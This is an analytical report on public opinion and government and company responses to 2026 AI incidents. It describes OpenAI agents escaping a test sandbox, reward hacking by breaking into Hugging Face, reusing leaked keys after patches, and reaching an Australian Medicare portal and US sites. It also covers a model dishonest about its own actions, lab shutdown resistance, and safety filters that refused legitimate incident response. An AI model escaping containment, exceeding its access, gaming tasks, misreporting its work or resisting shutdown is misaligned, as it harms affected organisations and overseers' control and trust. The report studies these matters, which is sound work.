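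Caution was also widespread outside the United States before the summer. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety. The preference was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance.

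The RAND players wanted Chinese help against a rogue AI, but public support for international rules was weaker in the United States and China than in some other countries. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People might feel differently about a joint emergency operation than about permanent regulation, but neither government could count on existing public demand for such an operation.

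People who fear AI may still support military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. In every country, people were least willing to support weapons that kill without human control. But those who saw more risk in AI were, on average, more supportive of military AI across the six uses in the survey. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have. If that is right, an AI attack could increase support for both tighter civilian rules and a larger military programme.

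### Worry that changes little

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and they made up a quarter of all voters. This doesn't show that they "don't care", as Jain's title says. A voter can be frightened of AI and still worry more about paying the rent. Others may think there is nothing useful they could do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its October poll, brought up the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

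People have also kept using AI even as their opinion of it worsened. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who said they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Only 21% trusted its information most of the time. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but half thought it was good for them personally.

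Unfamiliarity doesn't explain this hostility very well. In Quinnipiac's poll, the youngest adults said they knew more about AI than older adults did, yet in Gallup's survey 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought it did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. They might have to use AI for work or study whatever their opinion of it. After an AI attack, many people would probably keep using AI products unless someone switched the products off or offered a convenient replacement.

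An earlier boycott fits this pattern. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the American military after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Removals of the ChatGPT app from American phones nearly quadrupled in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, while Anthropic's app, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Many of those users were evidently switching to a company they liked better rather than giving up AI.

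### Data centres, strikes and robotaxis

Americans have opposed AI most effectively by fighting data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that by October 2026, leaders in New York and Connecticut had approved moratoriums or spoken out against large sites. Most Democrats (85%) and Republicans (55%) opposed a local data centre.

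Most of this opposition seems to be about living near a data centre. In March, Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include fear of AI, so the question could not show how many opponents also had that concern. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a data centre in their own community and 66% opposed new ones anywhere in the country. Local noise can't explain the second figure, but higher electricity bills, environmental worries or a general dislike of AI could.

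The share of people who oppose data centres also depends on the answers a survey offers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and let them say they were neutral about a data centre in their area. Only 49% opposed one, and 30% were neutral. Many people who say they are opposed when a survey has no neutral option may not feel strongly enough to attend a planning meeting.

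Fear for jobs has produced much larger organised action than fear of rogue AI. About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit studios' use of AI, and won rules on it in their contract. Pay was at least as important to them. Unlike people who fear extinction, the strikers had a union, an employer to bargain with and a loss they could foresee in their own careers.

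Attacks on robotaxis look more like the destruction of machines that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise worried about, but the attackers' motives vary. In 2018 The New York Times reported at least 21 attacks on Waymo's self-driving vans around Chandler, Arizona, over about two years. People threw rocks, slashed a tyre and tried to run vans off the road. One man said a van had nearly hit his son. In San Francisco in 2023, activists who wanted fewer cars on the streets put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis to disable them. A crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year there burned an empty Waymo car in February 2024, without giving a clear reason. In June 2025, demonstrators in Los Angeles set fire to several Waymos during protests against immigration raids.

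A robotaxi is an easy target because it has no driver who could be hurt or fight back, it belongs to a large company, and it is easy to find. If a rogue AI attacked the electricity grid, a frightened crowd might well burn the nearest robotaxi, even though it had no part in the attack. But we can't judge how likely that is from the earlier attacks on robotaxis, because hardly any of the attackers mentioned a fear of rogue AI.

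### Protest and violence over rogue AI

People who fear a rogue AI have mostly protested peacefully and in small numbers. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that it stop developing more powerful AI, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026 had better-known speakers, including the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum of politicians and experts, not a mass demonstration.

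A very few people have threatened or used violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence. The group disowned him and repeated that it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI.

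Violence over data centres has a different motive, even if the targets overlap. Also in April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". The police would need to distinguish the two motives, because a council's refusal of permission may satisfy someone who objects to a building but will not satisfy someone who expects extinction.

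These attacks came before the July disclosure, so the summer's incidents did not cause them. They were also extremely rare. If 27% of American voters think extinction is likely, that is tens of millions of people, and only a handful have been violent. An AI attack that killed people would anger them in a way that arguments about the future mostly do not, and would probably lead more of them to act. The polls give no basis for estimating how many.

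### The campaign for GPT-4o

Some members of the public have campaigned to keep an AI running. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users complained that they had lost a friend, a confidant or a writing partner whose manner they preferred. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged users' delusions or suicides. Thousands of people nevertheless signed petitions to save it, and the campaign continued under the hashtag #keep4o after the withdrawal, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. As ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, that could mean several hundred thousand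 people.

Like the laboratory participants who hesitated to switch off a begging robot, these users cared about a machine they did not believe had harmed them. They might have abandoned GPT-4o quickly if it had attacked a hospital. But investigators need time to establish what an AI has done, and meanwhile loyal users could insist that their model was innocent, press the company to restore it, or look for copies to run themselves. A hostile AI that could still talk to its users could also ask them for help.

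## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into an Australian government health portal and the servers of Hugging Face. They also used several American government websites in unauthorised ways. The incidents hurt no one, but the people who dealt with them had no script to follow, unlike the players in a crisis exercise.

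### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the open internet, and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

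| Stage | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Detection | By 13 July; 19–20 July | Hugging Face found the intruders; a week later OpenAI realised that they were its own agents |
| Disclosure | 16 July; 21 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI announced its part in it |
| Company action | 13 July; 20–25 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off; OpenAI blocked the test, then stopped the research model |
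| State action | From 23 July | Two members of Congress introduced a kill-switch bill; federal and state inquiries followed |

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May. On 26 May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the security test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it failed, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again by a different route.

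People at OpenAI noticed the trouble several times, but each alert looked like a fault in one piece of software, so they treated it as one. The managers responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Officials in the European crisis exercises had a similar problem and spent their time debating whether a series of incidents amounted to an emergency.

Hugging Face responded faster, though it knew much less. The agents entered its systems on a Saturday, and their access ended on Monday, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had called in the police but could not say whose AI it was. It thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring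 its safeguards, or used a freely downloadable model that had none.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The attribution was quick and certain because OpenAI recognised the traces of its own agents and said so, which a foreign government or a criminal would not have done. Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI from the server name alone.

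After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face used AI of its own to detect and investigate the agents' attack. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag the break-in. The company then gave records of more than 17,000 actions to AI agents, which reconstructed the attack in hours; people would have needed days.

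Hugging Face first tried advanced commercial models that ran on their providers' computers, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the attack records were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) attributed the problem to the guardrails of an unnamed model from a leading American company, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that the filters could not distinguish someone launching an attack from someone responding to one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety filters, and advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before they need it.

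Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had expected that defenders would need AI to counter AI, but in the reported discussions, none of them anticipated that the defenders' AI would refuse to help. A hospital or power company under attack could run into the same filters, and few of them have the computers to run a large model themselves. AI companies could let trusted security teams bypass the filters, but they would have to decide whom to trust before an emergency.

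It was reasonable for Hugging Face to use a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in this case. The company ran the model on its own computers, so it didn't have to send Z.ai any data. The choice would be harder if investigators suspected China, because nobody could be certain that a Chinese model would report every sign of Chinese involvement.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and tried another. It got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. (It was still 18 June in the United States, which is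 why some accounts give that date. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) says 18 July, but the documents contradict it.)

| Stage | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | An agent got into the Medicare statistics portal |
| Detection | By 12 August | OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs |
| Disclosure | 10 September; 24 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal; the prime minister told the public |
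| Company action | 10–22 September | OpenAI described the flaw to the agency and briefed officials |
| State action | From 11 September | Officials confirmed the flaw, closed the portal and moved its data; ministers set up a taskforce and planned a law for 2027 |

The Australian government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. Nobody noticed it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

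OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, in an Australian government inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep, and started checking the claim after the weekend. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had good reason to complain that OpenAI took too long and used the wrong channel. But his own government also lost more than a week, which the agent could have used if it had still been active.

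Albanese told OpenAI's Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". He announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges against the company and examine why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable" and a warning about technology built without safeguards. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles also described the impact as relatively minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

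Australians have had far worse data breaches than the Medicare one. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including a 2022 breach that exposed personal and health information from about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. Ministers reacted strongly to the Medicare breach because an AI agent had carried it out, as Slovic's work on unfamiliar hazards would predict.

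Legislators have responded more quickly to harmful incidents than to novel ones. Within about two months of the Optus and Medibank breaches in 2022, Australia's parliament raised the maximum fine for serious privacy breaches to at least A$50 million. The government's planned AI safety law is due in 2027. The comparison is a little unfair, because raising a fine in an existing law is much easier than writing a new law about AI.

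A prosecution would also be difficult, because hacking offences usually require somebody to have intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in. Marles said the taskforce would look at whether existing law suits such cases.

### American government websites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported the disclosure alongside separate findings from Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems.

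| Stage | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Summer | Agents took public data from sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau; one tried and failed to hack an Education Department site |
| Detection | By September | OpenAI found the SEC and Census cases in its own review; Transluce found the Education Department case |
| Disclosure | September | OpenAI notified agencies, then told the public on 25 September |
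| Company action | September | OpenAI continued its review and began examining Transluce's findings |
| State action | 25–26 September | The agencies checked their systems and said they had found no harm |

These incidents involved three different kinds of conduct, as Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* points out. At the SEC, the agents read public material and shared some of it on an online forum. At the Census Bureau, the data was also public, but an agent reached it with someone else's login details, which it had found online. The attempt on the Education Department's civil rights office was a crude attack. Transluce traced that agent to OpenAI only tentatively, and it also found activity aimed at other federal and state sites that it could not clearly attribute to anyone.

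The American agencies responded calmly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the SEC knows of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and that the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, stresses that the data was public. A day earlier, the Australian prime minister had talked about criminal charges. The responses differed partly because the American cases caused less harm. Australia was also dealing with a foreign company that had kept it waiting, while the American agencies were dealing with a domestic company whose industry the president strongly supports.

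### What the companies changed

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to review the models' behaviour and publish their own report. In mid-September it introduced a procedure for tracking and disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour, and revealed six more. Altman admitted that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

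OpenAI also stopped work several times. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it rewrote its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

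Around the same time, OpenAI scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest in tests about what it had or hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, though these defects would also make a rogue AI hard to catch.

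In November, OpenAI then announced Control Room, a central system intended to make its research jobs easier to stop. Control Room must authorise every request these jobs make to a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that when someone orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses its further requests, so within 35 seconds the model can produce nothing more for that job. Every job also stops if Control Room itself fails.

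A faster switch would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's staff decided against stopping the test after the alert on 27 June and had such tests running again within two days of the alert on 5 July. The more relevant change is that a second AI model now monitors each advanced model in training and can order a stop itself. OpenAI says this monitor caught the September incident. Control Room governs only requests to models on OpenAI's own research computers, so it could not stop a copy running elsewhere.

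OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the rest of the new regime. The company now trains its most advanced models without a live connection to the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so it can find the gaps first. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also started to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It conceded in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that its own safety cases fall short of the standard in aviation or nuclear power.

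OpenAI lost time and at least one product because of these changes, so they were more than public relations. But they apply only to OpenAI, which can drop them at any time. A planned standards body for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might make dropping them more embarrassing, but the companies would still be setting their own rules.

Anthropic slowed down too, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the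 delay, and its competitors have not stopped. A company that delays training alone can make its own models safer, but it gives governments little extra time to prepare.

### Calls for a slowdown and the president's reply

Amodei had called for slower development in an essay on 12 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Later that month, the heads of several AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate AI. OpenAI also said it would work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, even if its models advanced more slowly as a result.

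President Trump responded on 14 September by calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Philip Morris did something similar when it supported the 2009 law that put cigarettes under a federal regulator. Rival tobacco companies complained that the law would protect the lead of Marlboro, its main brand. A suspicious president could conclude that the big AI companies wanted rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford. That would be a reason to examine the proposed rules, but it wouldn't show whether the danger is real.

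The hopeful argument about warning shots was that leaders would act to save their own lives once they understood the danger. Trump's reply doesn't refute this argument, but it shows how much the argument depends on leaders accepting that the danger is real, which he does not. Within two months, an AI had broken into a company and four of the industry's best-known leaders had called for a slowdown, and Trump still wasn't persuaded.

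Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House was about to leave for its election break, so quick action was unlikely anyway.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the federal government order an AI system shut down. Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical" (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

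The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their models producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

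- a system interferes with a lawful order to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from those monitoring it;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if five days then passed without an answer, the appeal would fail. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

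A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For the smallest company covered, defying an order for 25 days could cost a year's revenue from the system. A much larger company could afford to defy an order for longer.

The bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cite. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a structured test, and the model that carried out most of the attack was not on sale. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents left it, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that the bill also exempts "other structured testing" and doesn't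 define it. The Medicare agent was taking part in an internal evaluation too. An exemption for testing makes sense, because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory, but it should not cover what agents do outside the laboratory.

Lieu and Moran's bill addresses a somewhat different problem from the break-in, probably because it was drafted before the break-in became public. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The incident gave Lieu and Moran an occasion to introduce a bill they already had ready, much as those who stress preparation would predict.

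On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wanted a vote before 3 January, when this Congress ends and unfinished bills lapse.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, also has sponsors from both parties. It would make developers report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could cover a laboratory test, which the Kill Switch Act might not. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding their own rules in several areas, which has complicated its progress. A separate group of 11 AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

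The American government already has some power to stop an AI company. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were very good at hacking. It describes this as an awkward use of the law, and a clear emergency power would be easier to defend in court. The episode also shows that an administration opposed to slowing AI development will still act against a model it considers a security threat, even if nothing has escaped.

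The UK government's AI Security Institute says it wants to work with AI developers on technical standards and is not trying to impose requirements on them. Its October 2026 post, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, finds that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage its risks. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

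### Whether these were ordinary engineering failures

Many engineers would call these incidents a series of security mistakes. Dubach presents the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of system design, in which the agents reached the internet through a service OpenAI had allowed them to use. OpenAI explains the agents' motives as reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to get a good score. Researchers have known about this problem for at least a decade. Some of the test's tasks were impossible as set, so an agent that kept trying had no option left except to cheat.

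OpenAI also found that the instructions and software included with the public version of ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same test. If so, customers are in much less danger than the headlines suggest. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anybody. A security consultant would have recommended most of the remedies, such as tighter isolation and better alerts, without knowing that AI was involved.

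This reading is largely right about the causes but less helpful about the response, because an ordinary fault doesn't change while someone repairs it. OpenAI closed one set of gaps on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another way out two days later. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. The agents didn't have to be hostile for the repairs to fail, as long as they kept looking for a way to finish the task.

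Even if a system is only badly designed, the people in charge of it may have to respond as if it were working against them and cut it off before they understand it. Engineering failures can also be disasters, as Chernobyl was.

### Who controls the information

Most of what anyone knows about these agents comes from OpenAI, which built them, searched its own records, chose the outside reviewers and decided when to publish. On 29 July, after Hugging Face had released a detailed account of the attack, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that account with the little OpenAI had offered. OpenAI later published a long technical report that is frank about the missed alerts, but outsiders can't tell what it leaves out.

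Outsiders discovered some of the incidents themselves. Hugging Face caught the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and Transluce found the attempt on the Education Department from data on the open web. But Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not gone through what it described as billions of old test and training runs.

OpenAI appears in every case here, perhaps because its agents behaved worst, because it searched hardest for incidents, or both. Hindustan Times mentions incidents involving agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google as well. Companies that search their records and publish the results get weeks of bad headlines, which they could avoid by never looking. Australia's anger about the delay gives companies a reason to report sooner, but the threat of prosecution discourages them from searching. A legal duty to report, with milder treatment for companies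 that come forward, would ease this conflict. The Kill Switch Act would go some way towards this by making voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines.

The three incidents are better evidence about the early stages of a response, when people have to decide whether anything serious has happened, than about later ones. They all came from one company and none involved physical harm, so they can't show how a government would respond to deaths.

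### How the warning-shot arguments have fared

The quickest responses came from people who could act alone or who already had a plan.

| Response | Days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 | Nobody unless it passes |
| OpenAI stops the research model | 4 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| OpenAI announces a pause in its largest planned training run | 28 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
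| Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown | 53 | Nobody |
| Britain's AI Security Institute calls for better practice | 83 | Nobody |
| OpenAI announces Control Room | 111 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| Australia passes an AI safety law | Planned for 2027 | Developers, presumably |

Four months after the disclosure, none of these responses had imposed a new legal obligation on an AI company. That is disappointing for anyone who hoped that a frightening but survivable incident would lead to strict rules. But legislatures usually take longer than four months to act, and Congress spent much of that time away campaigning.

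The prediction that people would shrug off AI incidents has been mostly wrong outside the White House. People joked about the Sydney chatbot's threats in 2023, but the nearly harmless break-ins of 2026 led to inquiries, bills in Congress and a telephone call between a prime minister and a chief executive. One likely reason is that Sydney only made threats, while the agents in 2026 broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied its private code.

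Inside OpenAI, however, the prediction held for weeks. The staff who saw the early alerts had strong reasons to care about them, but they patched the system and carried on.

OpenAI's agents behaved in alarming but clumsy ways in June, July and September, and testers caught GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty before it went on sale. These failures have given people more chances to learn than they would have had if, as some argue, an AI capable enough to frighten people would be too clever to reveal itself before it could win. It would be unwise to count on many more, since each time OpenAI catches a model, later models could learn what its monitors can detect.

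Some evidence supports the fear that a shock would lead people to build AI faster. In its technical report, OpenAI calls for defenders to use AI much more, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. Both are probably right, but both also have a commercial interest because they host or sell AI models. However, OpenAI also gave up training time and a product launch, which it would not have done if it were using the incident purely as an advertisement.

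Nobody retaliated during the four days after Hugging Face's announcement, when the attacker was still unidentified, or afterwards. Hugging Face complained to the police but did not publicly accuse a foreign state in those four days. After OpenAI came forward, politicians blamed OpenAI, although in experiments people often blame an AI more than its user when the AI chose the harmful method. Officials have practical reasons to blame the company instead, since they can summon, fine or prosecute a company but not an AI agent.

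Marles and Albanese still talked about the agent as if it were a burglar. Marles said it had scaled a fence, and Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

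## Why human enemies are a poor guide to how an AI would behave

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had to guess the rogue agents' goals because the agents did not communicate. Officials facing a silent human enemy would draw on what they know about people. They usually assume that an enemy fears death, cares about its reputation, gives way to a strong enough threat, retaliates when hurt, answers to one leader and can surrender. An AI system may fit some of these assumptions, but officials cannot safely rely on any of them.

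Experienced officers have also struggled to interpret an AI that was acting openly. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced ChatGPT, which played Russia in a dispute over a drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT responded with armed coastguard ships, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged media footage.

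The attachés found these moves realistic but could not tell what they were meant to achieve. ChatGPT once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian purpose. It also kept up the pressure largely regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe blames the instructions, which gave ChatGPT priorities to weigh but no clear objective, so the attachés may have been looking for a plan that did not exist.

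### Death, leaders and surrender

A threat to kill works on most people because death is permanent. An AI model is a set of files, and anyone who has those files can restart it or run a thousand instances at once. Deleting one of those instances would reduce the system's capacity by a thousandth.

A system that doesn't fear death may still resist being switched off. Models have done so in laboratory tests, and an agent can't finish its task once somebody has stopped it. For the same reason, a threat of shutdown might work on an agent that could get more of its task done by complying than by resisting. But officials would have to know the task before they could make such a threat.

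Copies of one model don't necessarily have a leader or take the same side. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, and in three of the games the same model played both leaders. When Claude Sonnet 4 played itself, one copy launched a large nuclear campaign on the fifth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two copies went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The copies followed the roles they had been given as rivals, even though they were the same model.

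An AI's surrender would be hard to accept. A defeated general can order an army to stop fighting, and the victors can arrest the general if the army fights on. If one instance of a rogue AI agreed to stop, an instance on another continent might not honor that promise, and a dormant copy might not know about it.

An AI can also cause harm as a by-product of an ordinary task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, a motive that would be hard to guess from the reasons human burglars break into buildings. In the invented blackout, an investigator would learn more from the agent's instructions than from any theory of what enemies want. Investigators who can't find the instructions, or don't know whose agent it is, lose their best clue to its aims.

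### Punishing and being punished

Researchers have used a public goods game to test how AI models respond to punishment. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token contributed gives 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the rounds go on. In earlier experiments with people, the average contribution in the final round was 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 when players could pay to punish one another.

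In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the same game with six sizes of Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5. Adding punishment slightly lowered the agents' final-round contributions, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it handed out in the next, with correlations from -0.13 to +0.12. Three of the six sizes tended to punish the players who had contributed most, while the largest punished those who had contributed least.

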